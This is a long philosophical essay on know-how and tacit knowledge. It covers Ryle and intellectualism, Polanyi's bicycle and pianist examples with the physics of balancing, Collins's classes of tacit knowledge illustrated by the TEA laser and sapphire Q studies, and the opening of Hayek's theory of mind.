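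Followers of Ryle usually answer that the injured instructor keeps a general ability and has lost only the means to use it. If a surgeon could give her new knees, she would probably manage the stunt after a few runs, whereas an instructor who had only ever taught it would have to learn it. That difference supports the followers of Ryle, because both instructors may know the same facts about the stunt. But the injured instructor is also a problem for Pavese's version of intellectualism, which ties practical knowledge to steps that a person can carry out. Both sides have to say that a person can keep an ability while unable to use it.

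Success by luck is harder to explain for those who think know-how is just a tendency to succeed. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie always taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, and he can't stand the tapping. She annoys him every time she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him. Intellectualists can easily explain why, since she is wrong about what annoys him. Ryle can explain it too, because he required a skilled performance to be governed by standards, and Susie's tapping isn't governed by any.

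Since a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier, most philosophers have held that a well-supported belief is not knowledge if it is true only by luck. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock, for example, does not know the time. Yuri Cath applied this to know-how. In his example, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book whose author deliberately filled it with misleading instructions, but the page on light bulbs happens to be correct. Charlie seems to know how to change a bulb, even though his belief about how to do it is true only by luck. If he does, his know-how cannot be knowledge that this is the way to change one.

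Stanley answered that people speak just as loosely about other kinds of knowledge. If a teacher hands out slips with city names on them, and only one child's slip has "Vienna" on it, we may say that child knows the capital of Austria. An experiment on people's intuitions about know-how and luck gave mixed results. Charlie's case is also a poor guide to skill in general, because changing a bulb takes little more than following instructions. Someone learning to swim from a textbook that was right only by luck would soon find out in the water which of its instructions worked.

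The best-known evidence from psychology concerns H.M., a patient whose surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a five-pointed star while watching it in a mirror, he improved over ten trials. Many psychologists conclude that the brain has a declarative system for facts and a separate procedural system for skills. Critics of intellectualism infer that at least some know-how is not knowledge of facts.

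Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer point out that H.M. could not start each trial until someone told him what the task was, so he did need some facts. But those facts don't explain why he improved, because he needed the same instructions on the last trial as on the first. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept that know-how involves more than declarative knowledge. Pavese suggests instead that the procedural system holds the practical representations that intellectualism needs anyway. If so, intellectualists can count what H.M. acquired as knowledge of a fact, but "knowing a fact" must then cover things a person can neither recall nor report. Amnesia is strong evidence against the idea that all know-how consists of facts people can remember, but much weaker evidence against this wider kind of intellectualism.

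Ryle would have asked whether H.M. had learned a skill at all. He distinguished drill, which can teach a circus seal its tricks, from training, which teaches people to judge and correct their own performance. Tracing a star in a mirror takes constant correction, so it is more than a trick. But it is a much narrower task than chess or cooking, which may not work in the same way.

Stanley has allowed that his analysis of how people talk might not fit what scientists discover. According to a review of his 2011 book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he grants that knowing how might even turn out to be "the phlogiston of folk psychology". Chemists once thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

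### Where the debate stands

The two sides have moved closer together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now think that know-how is simply an ability. David Löwenstein describes it as an ability to do something intelligently, guided by an understanding of the activity. On the other side, Stanley and Williamson argued in 2017 that a skill is a disposition to come to know facts as one needs them, rather than a store of facts. On this view, a tennis player comes to know how to return each ball as it arrives. Their account was partly an answer to Hubert Dreyfus, who had objected that a stock of facts could not explain how skilled people cope with unfamiliar situations. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, thinks that a theory of know-how faces two demands that are hard to reconcile, one concerning skill and the other rationality.

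Stephen Hetherington has gone further than most of Ryle's followers and argued that knowing a fact is itself an ability, for example to answer questions and give reasons. Ryle had pointed in this direction with the example of someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley. If this person is told how far Nettlebed, which is on the way, is from Henley but cannot work out how far it is from Oxford, Ryle said, we would deny that they still know the distance they recite.

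In *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julia Tanney argues that much of the recent debate misunderstands Ryle. She thinks he was rejecting any attempt to explain intelligence by inner acts of grasping propositions, not comparing two states of mind. If someone grasps a proposition in a practical manner, we can ask whether they grasped it properly and in the right manner, and the regress begins again. Tanney thinks that calling the process automatic stops the regress but doesn't explain why the action was intelligent. She also distrusts the argument from grammar. We can say that her puppy, who has learned to sit on command, knows how to sit when told or knows that he should, but nobody would therefore credit him with two kinds of knowledge.

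The puppy example is a good reason not to derive a theory of the mind from English sentences. Tanney's argument about automatic processes is less convincing. An explanation of something intelligent may well have to end in parts that are not intelligent, just as an explanation of how a calculator does long division ends in switches. Tanney doubts that an account of such a mechanism would still be about thinking, because thinking is something people do well or badly, not something that merely happens in them. But Pavese could reply that the whole performance can be good or bad even if its smallest steps cannot.

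### Knowledge that people can state only by pointing

Ryle wrote that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he denied that stating it would pass on the skill. Experts, he said, can only show what they know by exercising it. Intellectualists need not think that every skill could be written down in a manual, because they can accept that some facts are impossible to state without a demonstration.

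Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe how he fights southpaws (left-handers). He can only go through the movements and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." What he says is true, and he knows it, but a reader would learn nothing from the same sentence in a boxing manual, because "this" refers to the movements. Many everyday facts are similar, such as that *this* is the tool for the job. So critics who argue that know-how cannot be knowledge of facts, because skilled people often cannot describe what they do, wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact can put it into words without pointing or demonstrating.

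Pointing has limits too. The boxer's way of fighting southpaws includes what he would do against a tall one or a tired one, and on any single occasion he shows only part of it. Someone who watches him might copy the wrong part, just as Wittgenstein's pupil continued the series wrongly from good examples. Even a spectator who picks out the right way may, like the non-swimmer at the side of the pool, learn the fact without gaining a practical grasp of it.

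Ted Poston has turned this into an objection. If Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, John can come to know it too. But Mark may know how John could swim and tell him, and John still won't know how to swim. Intellectualists reply that telling fails to pass on some knowledge of facts too. A witness to a murder knows what happened in a way that a jury hearing about it does not, although what the witness knows is still a fact.

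If that reply is right, an intellectualist can hold both that a cyclist knows a fact about riding and that no book could teach a beginner to ride. The cyclist's knowledge would not be explicit by the definition used here, because "like this" is of no use to a reader who cannot see the rider. Whether someone else could replace the gesture with a full description depends on the skill, and for changing a light bulb a good page of instructions is enough.

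## Riding a bicycle: Polanyi's account of skill

Ryle and the intellectualists disagreed about what kind of knowledge a cyclist has. Polanyi was more interested in why the cyclist cannot put that knowledge into words, and he thought the explanation was how attention works. People can usually describe what they are attending to, but a skilled person also relies on many things without attending to them, and can describe these only poorly or not at all.

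Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, called these two kinds of awareness focal and subsidiary. We have focal awareness of whatever we are attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the things we rely on to attend to it. Someone who feels their way through a dark room with a stick for the first time notices it jerking against their palm. With practice they stop noticing the jerks and feel the table leg at the far end of the stick. They still rely on the jerks to find the table leg, but they now attend *from* the jerks *to* the table leg. Polanyi called this merging of particulars into a whole "integration", and it is what he meant by tacit knowing.

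Recognising faces was one of Polanyi's favourite examples. We can pick out a familiar face among a million others, but usually cannot say how. He described how the British police of the time helped witnesses reconstruct a face from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. The witness chose the closest match for each feature, but the resulting picture was only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

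Subsidiary awareness can be conscious or unconscious. When we judge how far away an object is, we rely both on small contractions of the eye muscles, which we cannot feel, and on the things around the object, which we could look at directly. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of their body, yet cannot state the principles that keep them balanced.

Polanyi drew support from an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. This shows that people can respond to a clue they cannot identify, though others may be able to identify it, as the experimenters could because they had chosen the syllables.

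### Why Polanyi thought no knowledge is wholly explicit

A statement is useful only to someone who understands it, and Polanyi thought that understanding a statement has the same structure as using the stick. A listener relies on the sounds of the words to attend to what they mean. If someone says "table" twenty times while concentrating on the sound and the movement of their lips, the meaning fades.

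He also imagined someone who has never seen a car learning a driving manual by heart. They must first work out which parts of the car the illustrations show, then sit at the wheel and try to do what the text says. By the time they can drive, they hardly think about the text. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) uses Polanyi's example of a map. A walker has to find their own position on the map and match the drawn streets to the real ones, and the map cannot do this for them. This is why Polanyi thought all knowledge rests on tacit knowing.

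Like Ryle's regress, this argument is convincing up to a point, but it does not show that any particular piece of a reader's understanding is impossible to state. If walkers misread the symbols on a map, the publisher can add a key. Readers have to understand the key too, so the publisher can never state everything they need to know, but might still be able to state any given part of it.

### The curve and the lean

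Polanyi's bicycle example is easier to test because he wrote down the rule. A bicycle leaning left will fall left unless its wheels move back under the rider, so the rider steers left, into the fall. According to Polanyi, the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance.

A simplified version follows from school physics. Treat the bicycle and rider as a single mass *m*, at a distance *L* from the line where the tyres touch the ground. They lean at an angle θ from the vertical and travel at speed *v* round a steady curve of radius *r*. From the rider's point of view, gravity tips the bicycle further over, with a turning effect of *mgL* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The centrifugal force pushes outwards and tips the bicycle back up, with a turning effect of (*mv*²/*r*)*L* cos θ. The lean stays constant when the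 two are equal:

*mgL* sin θ = (*mv*²/*r*)*L* cos θ

The mass and the distance cancel out, which leaves:

*r* = *v*²/(*g* tan θ)

For small angles, tan θ is almost proportional to θ, so the relation reduces to Polanyi's rule. At 5 metres a second, an ordinary cycling speed, a lean of 5 degrees requires a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres. If the wheels are a metre apart, the rider has to turn the front wheel by about 2 degrees in the first case and 8 in the second, which is one reason slow cyclists wobble.

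The formula describes a bicycle that stays at the same lean. A rider who wants to come upright has to steer more sharply than the formula specifies. The formula also doesn't cover how a turn begins. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly left, which moves the wheels to the left and makes the bicycle lean to the right. This is called countersteering, and most cyclists do it without knowing. The computer scientist Matthew Cook learned of it from a simulated bicycle. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook (2004) recalls suspecting a bug in the program because the bicycle turned right only when he pushed the handlebars to the left.

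The formula also leaves out what the bicycle does. Many bicycles can stay up without a rider if they are moving fast enough, because they steer into a fall on their own. The usual explanations were that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, or that it trails behind the steering axis like the wheel of a shopping trolley. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, built a bicycle with extra wheels spinning backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect, and with the front wheel touching the ground slightly ahead of the steering axis. When it was moving faster than 2.3 metres a second, it still recovered after they hit it from the side. They found no simple explanation of why it steers by the right amount at the right time. So on an ordinary bicycle at a moderate speed, the bicycle itself does some of what looks like the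 rider's skill.

### What riders know and what they do

Polanyi claimed that riders do not know the formula and that knowing it would not enable anyone to ride. These claims are easy to confuse with a third, that no stated rule could keep a bicycle upright, and people sometimes cite the bicycle as if it proved the third.

Most riders do not know the formula, and those who do learned it from physics, not from riding. They may not even follow it unconsciously. For *The Skill of Bicycle Riding*, Doyle (1987) built a bicycle without the usual self-steering, so every movement of the handlebars had to come from the rider. A few people, including members of Doyle's family, rode it slowly and blindfolded while instruments recorded how it leaned and steered.

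The records suggested that the riders continuously turned the handlebars at a rate that matched how fast the bicycle was tipping, after a delay of about 60 milliseconds, and also gave them a short corrective push when the lean passed a certain limit. The continuous turning did not follow Polanyi's rule, which depends on how far the bicycle is leaning. The riders said they were unaware of correcting their lean. When Doyle programmed the same two responses into a simulated bicycle, it moved almost exactly as the real one had.

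Doyle had therefore written down something the riders could not say, at least for riding slowly in a straight line. The account may not apply to riding in general, since Doyle managed to record only one run with turns, and in 2011 Kooijman and colleagues still described how people balance as an open question.

The delay also helps explain why knowing a rule does not enable people to ride. Doyle cites experiments in which people took about 200 milliseconds to react deliberately to a signal, more than three times as long as the riders took to respond to tipping. A rider who had to notice the lean, remember the formula and work out the curve would be much slower than that.

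A reversed bicycle provides a more direct test. The engineer and YouTube presenter Destin Sandlin rode one geared so that the front wheel turned the opposite way from the handlebars. *The right way to ride the wrong bike* points out that this only changes a plus to a minus in the mathematics of control, and that in theory the bicycle is no harder to balance. The rule for a skilled cyclist is to steer the other way. Sandlin knew that rule from the start but needed eight months of daily practice to ride the bicycle.

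Unlike a complete beginner, Sandlin also had old habits to overcome. But beginners cannot rely on a simple rule either. *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle* explains that they have to learn how much to steer for each lean at each speed, and that at first they overcorrect, turning the handlebars rapidly from side to side. Steering into the fall is good advice, but it does not specify how far to turn the handlebars.

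### Machines that ride

Machines show that the third claim is false. Cook asked people to steer his simulated bicycle from a keyboard and then to describe what they were doing. They said they concentrated on the angle of lean, and Cook turned this into two instructions. The first sets a target lean in proportion to how far the bicycle is from its intended direction, up to a limit. The second sets the force on the handlebars:

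force = *a* × (target lean − actual lean) − *b* × (rate at which the lean is changing)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that the programmer chooses. The program worked almost immediately and could ride towards a series of targets, which none of the people had managed to do reliably. Cook had also recorded their rides and searched the data for patterns, but learned little from it. The riders themselves told him more, perhaps because they had only just learned the skill and still remembered what they had worked out.

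Written rules have worked on real machines as well as in simulation, where the bicycle does not skid and the rider has no body to lean. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle (2026)* describes how early mathematical work on bicycles led to machines that balance by steering, such as Ghostrider, a riderless motorcycle that travelled outdoors at high speed. Balancing by steering alone is harder at low speeds, so engineers often added flywheels or gyroscopes.

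Other machines learn to ride by trial and error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CycleRL*, compared a controller trained this way with three written control laws in 10,000 simulated rides. The written laws kept the bicycle up in 76.5, 93.2 and 96.4 per cent of rides, and the learned controller in 99.9 per cent, even though it rode at a range of speeds and the others at only one. The best written law balanced for about ten minutes at a stretch, and the learned controller for more than half an hour.

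The difference was greater on a real 25-kilogram bicycle, where the learned controller succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the written laws could not keep the bicycle up at all. But Liu and colleagues had adjusted those laws only in simulation. They had trained the learned controller on simulated bicycles of many weights and on surfaces with varying grip. The comparison shows that a written law can fail when the real bicycle differs from the one its designers assumed, but not that every written law would have failed.

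Learning by trial and error still requires some things to be written down. Liu and colleagues had to write a scoring formula that rewarded the machine for staying up, keeping to the right speed and direction, and steering smoothly. Cook had found such a formula surprisingly difficult to write. When he rewarded the simulated bicycle for staying upright, it almost stopped and spun its handlebars in circles. When he rewarded speed, it swooped from side to side, and when he rewarded riding in a straight line, it went perfectly straight until it fell over.

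Learned controllers can now do more than balance. Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a bicycle robot to do wheelies and front flips and to jump onto tables up to a metre high. It made 94 per cent of its jumps onto a single table, but only half of its attempts at three tables. For the flips, the engineers gave it an example movement to imitate, and a separate program decides when to switch stunts. Nobody seems to have written a control law for a bicycle's front flip. That may only mean learning was easier, since *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) says earlier work on control laws concentrated on basic tasks such as balancing and reaching a target.

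Polanyi wrote that the bicycle formula is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". That is true of people, but a computer can apply a control law without understanding it. Polanyi could reply that the engineers supplied the understanding when they chose what to measure and adjusted the constants. The laws that failed on the real bicycle support this reply, because someone still had to fit them to the bicycle. But the engineers did not need to be able to ride. Keeping a bicycle upright, the standard example of tacit knowledge, is therefore tacit only in the weak sense. Riding in traffic requires other kinds of judgement, which the control laws do not cover.

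### The pianist's fingers

Polanyi also thought that people can lose a skill, at least briefly, by attending to its parts. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers may be unable to go on playing, because they no longer experience the movements as part of the music. In 1962 he wrote that someone who managed to focus completely on the elements of a skill could not perform it at all. Four years later he added that the loss is "hardly ever complete", and Tsoukas notes that pianists can recover by turning their attention back to the music.

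Polanyi's claim that attending to the details of a skill disrupts it is partly true by definition. He held that we cannot rely on something while attending to it exclusively for its own sake, so a pianist who attended only to their fingers would, by his definition, have stopped using them to make music. Experiments can test the more interesting claim that ordinary, partial attention makes skilled people perform worse.

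In 2002 the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues reported an experiment in which footballers dribbled a ball through a line of cones. In one condition the players also had to listen for a particular word, which distracted them. In the other they had to notice which side of their foot was touching the ball. Experienced players using their stronger foot did better when they were distracted than when they attended to the foot. Novices, and experienced players using their weaker foot, did better when they attended to the foot. Experienced golfers likewise putted more accurately when they were distracted than when they monitored their stroke.

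These results support Polanyi in part. Attending to their movements made skilled players worse at dribbling, but they could still do it. It helped people who had not yet mastered the skill, which fits his remark that studying the parts of a skill can be useful in training. However, footballers do not normally ask themselves which side of their foot is touching the ball. This unhelpful question may have distracted the skilled players, and they might not have got worse if they had attended to something more useful.

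What people attend to seems to matter. In 1998 Gabriele Wulf and colleagues found that people learning to use a ski simulator did better if they concentrated on the wheels under its platform than on their feet, although the wheels were directly beneath their feet. This may be because, as in Polanyi's account of the stick, the learners could rely on their feet while attending to what their feet were moving. Cook's riders also benefited from concentrating on the lean of the bicycle, which resulted from what they did with the handlebars.

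Even if attending to a skill always disrupted it, this would limit only what people can report while performing. Doyle's instruments recorded how the handlebars moved without distracting the riders, and a pianist can watch a film of their hands after the concert. Polanyi might object that the pianist would see only moving fingers and not what each movement contributes to the music. But the pianist could still say which finger struck which key, and stop the film to work out why.

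## Three reasons knowledge goes unsaid

Someone cycling to work has to balance and also deal with traffic. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thought Polanyi had missed how different these two abilities are. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three classes according to why it goes unsaid.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. In the second case, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences", the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't know to ask. The shop manager's knowledge of the sticking door is relational and, like much knowledge of this kind, merely inarticulate.

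Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things people can do with their bodies and brains but cannot explain how they do. Collins thinks science could in principle describe all of it. Skilled typists, for example, slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned, but a typing machine could follow written rules at full speed. He concludes that the difficulty comes from the human body, not the task.

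Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that individuals use but that belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language. People acquire it by living among others who have it. Collins says that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow. So even for his strongest class of tacit knowledge, he does not claim that nobody could ever put it into words.

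Riding a bicycle in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge as well as the somatic tacit knowledge needed to balance. Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes a magazine article in which Collins wrote that safe riding depends on unspoken conventions, which vary between places and times. Suppose a driver waiting in a side road looks straight at an approaching cyclist. In one city this may mean that the driver will wait, and in another that the driver has checked that the cyclist has room to brake. A resident could warn a visitor about that look, but Collins thought it impossible to describe such conventions from moment to moment, and inferred that only humans could know them.

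Collins wrote that if a robot could ride by using Polanyi's formula, that part of cycling would be "not quite so tacit after all". In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) questions this part of the scheme, asking why a robot elsewhere should affect what kind of knowledge a human cyclist has. Collins replies that he studies knowledge as a kind of stuff that passes between people, not as something people experience, though he admits he has not fully worked this out. The puzzle mostly disappears if we specify who cannot put the knowledge into words, because the robot's programmer could state something about balancing that the cyclist still couldn't.

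### A laser that nobody could build from a journal

According to Collins, the three classes usually occur together and feel alike to anyone who lacks the knowledge, because in each case the learner needs contact with people who have it. He admits that he did not distinguish between them in his earlier work, including two studies of physicists.

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, soon known as the TEA laser, which it had kept secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The case suited his purpose because it was easy to judge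 a laboratory's success by whether its laser worked.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two scientists described failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Even after visiting successful laboratories, scientists often failed, then made more visits and calls.

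Secrecy was part of the explanation. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". This worked because visitors did not know what to ask.

In other cases the expert was mistaken about what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible, and Collins estimated that it could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to others. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

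Collins described another hidden difficulty in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A heavy capacitor supplied current to the laser's top electrode through a lead that had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the lead too long. The diagram correctly showed what was connected to what, but not how far apart to put the parts.

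This evidence supports the relational class. Once someone had noticed that the lead mattered, they could pass it on in a single sentence, and Collins now classes much of what the laser builders knew as relational. In 1974 he had drawn a bolder conclusion, that all knowledge includes tacit rules which "may be impossible to formulate in principle". The laser evidence does not establish this conclusion or show that contact is always necessary, and Collins granted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without any contact.

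Thornton doubts that making the lead short counted as knowledge, because some scientists got the length right only by copying it, without knowing that it mattered. Collins would answer that to know something is to know how to do something, and these scientists knew how to build a laser. Both can be right. The scientists had this know-how before anyone knew that the lead had to be short, just as a cyclist can know how to ride without knowing any mechanics.

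### Silk thread and pork fat

The second study concerned measurements of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. The higher a crystal's Q, the more slowly its vibrations die away, and physicists building detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Before the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

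*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group at Glasgow University that was trying to repeat the measurement. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the group tried twenty ways of hanging it without getting above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was worse than he had said. They still trusted him, because they had seen how carefully he worked. He returned in June 1999 with another piece, and after a week with 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

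The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes the Q look lower than it is. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and spent half as long pumping out the air before trial runs, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. Anyone could have described these choices in a letter, but neither side had thought to mention them.

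The Glasgow group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value if several runs in one morning agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggested that scientists could convey part of this in print by reporting how many attempts a result took. He imagined a paper stating that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs.

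The grease was harder to describe. The thread needs a thin film of fat where it touches the crystal. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. One experimenter told Collins he could "sort of tell" from the look of the greasy band whether there was enough. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group copied the ear method, found that some people's skin worked better than others', and began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

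Most of the knowledge that passed from Moscow to Glasgow was relational. Judging the amount of grease is closer to somatic knowledge, because the experimenter can see the right amount but can't specify it, and an instrument could presumably measure the film. In 2001 Collins used an older list of five kinds of tacit knowledge, including one that resembled the ability to speak one's native language. He found no sign that the groups had passed on this kind, since they already shared what he called the language of science. Neither study therefore gives direct evidence for collective tacit knowledge, the class that matters most to Collins. The evidence for it comes from language and everyday life.

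### Showing as a way of saying

Philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton argue that people can articulate all knowledge, but some of it only on the spot, not in general terms that make sense anywhere. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John McDowell, someone sees a colour they have no name for but can still say "that shade". A companion looking at the same wall would know exactly which colour they meant, but someone at a paint shop on the telephone would not.

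A skill requires more than a shared view. Gascoigne and Thornton (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and language*, say that a skilled person must give a demonstration, and that the pupil must have "eyes to see" its point. With the grease, for example, Checkhov could hold up a thread and say "this much", and people who had hung dozens of crystals would have understood him.

If this is right, Collins's classes describe knowledge that people cannot convey at a distance but can convey in person. A local cyclist could ride ahead of a visitor and call out "now" at each gap in the traffic. Someone might object that a few examples never settle how to go on, as Wittgenstein's pupil shows. Thornton answers with Wittgenstein's remark that he can give the pupil any explanation he can give himself, so the teacher is not holding back a fuller one.

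Reviewing Gascoigne and Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge* in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2014), Stephen Turner argued that they had redefined the terms instead of explaining tacit knowledge. The sentence "That is a way to ride a bicycle" leaves out the skill, which is what people wanted to understand. The philosopher Esther Meek, siding with Polanyi, objected in her own review that the book treats explicit knowledge as the ideal that tacit knowledge must live up to, whereas Polanyi thought explicit statements become knowledge only when someone relies on them tacitly.

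Much depends on how the pupil learns to recognise what is being shown. Allen (2019), in *The Tacit Dimensions of Normative Rules*, retells Polanyi's example of an expert who can distinguish real epileptic seizures from hysterical ones but cannot list the signs. The expert tells students to watch, and eventually they learn to tell the seizures apart. On the first day, when the students see only two similar fits, the expert is training them, and it would be a stretch to say that the expert has articulated the difference. Later, when they have learned to look, "notice that" may be enough to teach them something new. Gascoigne and Thornton are right about the grease because the Glasgow physicists lacked only one piece of knowledge, whereas a beginner would have lacked nearly all of it.

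### Does a community know anything?

Turner (2013) also objects to the collective class, arguing in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". Evidence that people learn from one another shows only that they interact, not that the group possesses anything beyond what each member has learned. On Turner's view, neighbours can come to speak alike just by forming similar habits as they listen to and correct one another.

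Collins's main evidence is that no individual controls a language. An emigrant who comes home after thirty years might use slang that everyone else has dropped. The emigrant remembers the language correctly, but people no longer talk that way. For Collins, this shows that the emigrant had only borrowed the language from its speakers. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of his work, reports that he compares the people in a society to the connected neurones of a single brain, and individuals to parasites feeding on what the society knows.

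Turner can explain the emigrant without any of this. Everyone else's habits changed as they talked to one another, and the emigrant missed those conversations. Collins replies that the social is like gravity in Newton's physics, in that nobody could see gravity or say how it worked, but it had consequences. But Newton's gravity yielded exact predictions that its rivals did not. Collins and Turner predict the same thing about the emigrant, and Turner assumes less.

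The class can still be useful if it describes how people acquire certain knowledge and keep it up to date, rather than where the knowledge is. Whichever of them is right, the emigrant has to spend time among current speakers. But if Turner is right, there is less reason to think the knowledge can't be stated. An observer could describe each person's habits, though the description would be long and would soon need revising.

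### A loaf, an accent, a queue and a client

A bread recipe involves all three of Collins's classes. The baker who wrote it may have forgotten to mention that their flour absorbs more water than most, which is relational knowledge. Feeling when the dough has been kneaded enough is somatic. A machine can do much of the work of a master baker Collins discusses, but he argues that the baker is still needed to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He counts this judgment as collective, because customers in one town may send back a crust that those in another prefer. But a baker who moves to a new town can ask customers what they like, so at least some of this knowledge is easy to state.

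Knowledge of a local accent is mainly somatic. Speakers cannot say what their tongues do, but a phonetician can. When an actor gets the accent slightly wrong, people from the area may notice at once without being able to say which sound was wrong, and the phonetician can find it in a recording. The correct pronunciation still depends on how people there speak now, which changes over time.

Queueing looks like collective knowledge, but a resident can explain most of it. At a bus stop where people stand about instead of forming a line, the rule is to notice who was there first and let them board first. It is harder to say whether someone who leaves to buy a newspaper keeps their place. Two residents may need to think about it, and then disagree. Their hesitation and disagreement are easier to explain if they have similar habits than if they are both consulting one hidden rule.

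Suppose the partners at an accountancy firm know to telephone a difficult client before sending her a bill, never to mention fees in December, and to worry when she stops complaining. Nobody has written this down, partly because she might see it and partly because one partner enjoys being indispensable. It is also local knowledge in Hayek's sense, since it is of no use with any other client. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins secrets are tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. Here the knowledge is tacit for the trainee who answers the client's next call, but not among the partners, who discuss her freely.

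How much a partner can tell a new colleague also depends on what the colleague already knows. An experienced accountant may only need to hear that the client is like one they both once dealt with, but worse. A trainee would learn nothing from that and would need examples, and perhaps a few calls to listen in on. Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, argues that people who put tacit knowledge into words construct a statement for a particular audience, using their understanding of that audience, rather than retrieving stored sentences. If so, the partner has no complete version of the advice to pass on and can only give each listener a version that suits them.

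Print has the same limitation, and its author cannot see who is reading. The number of visits a laboratory needed before its laser worked depended partly on what its staff could already do. The Moscow team had published a book, available in English since 1985, that recommended pork fat for the thread and included a drawing of a crystal hanging from a very short thread. Collins points out that a reader could easily assume the drawing was not to scale. The Glasgow group kept using long threads until they saw Checkhov hang a crystal on a short one.

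## Hayek's argument that a mind cannot fully explain itself

Collins allowed that some genius might one day explain even collective tacit knowledge, but Hayek (1952) argued in *The Sensory Order* that no mind could ever fully explain its own workings. If he was right, people will never put everything they know into words, however hard they try.

Hayek had sketched the theory behind this claim as a student more than thirty years earlier. He recalled in the preface that he was convinced at the time that he had solved an important problem, but could not say exactly what it was.

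### The mind as a sorting apparatus

Hayek held that to perceive something is to classify it. When we see a lemon, we see that it is yellow, oval and about the size of an egg, and it shares each of these properties with other things. On his theory, the eye sends the brain nerve impulses, not a ready-made sensation of yellow. An impulse is one of yellow because of its place in the network of nerve fibres, which determines what further impulses it sets off.

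The same impulse can have different effects depending on which other impulses occur with it. In a kitchen with a kettle on the stove, a whistle makes someone think of tea, but on a railway platform it makes them step back from the edge. For Hayek, what the whistle means to the hearer consists of connections like these. Over the years, experience builds them into what he called a "map" of how events in the world go together. The map changes only slowly, and the brain uses it to form a "model" of the current situation. In the kitchen, for example, several impulses occur together and set off others, and the person comes to expect that the kettle will boil over.

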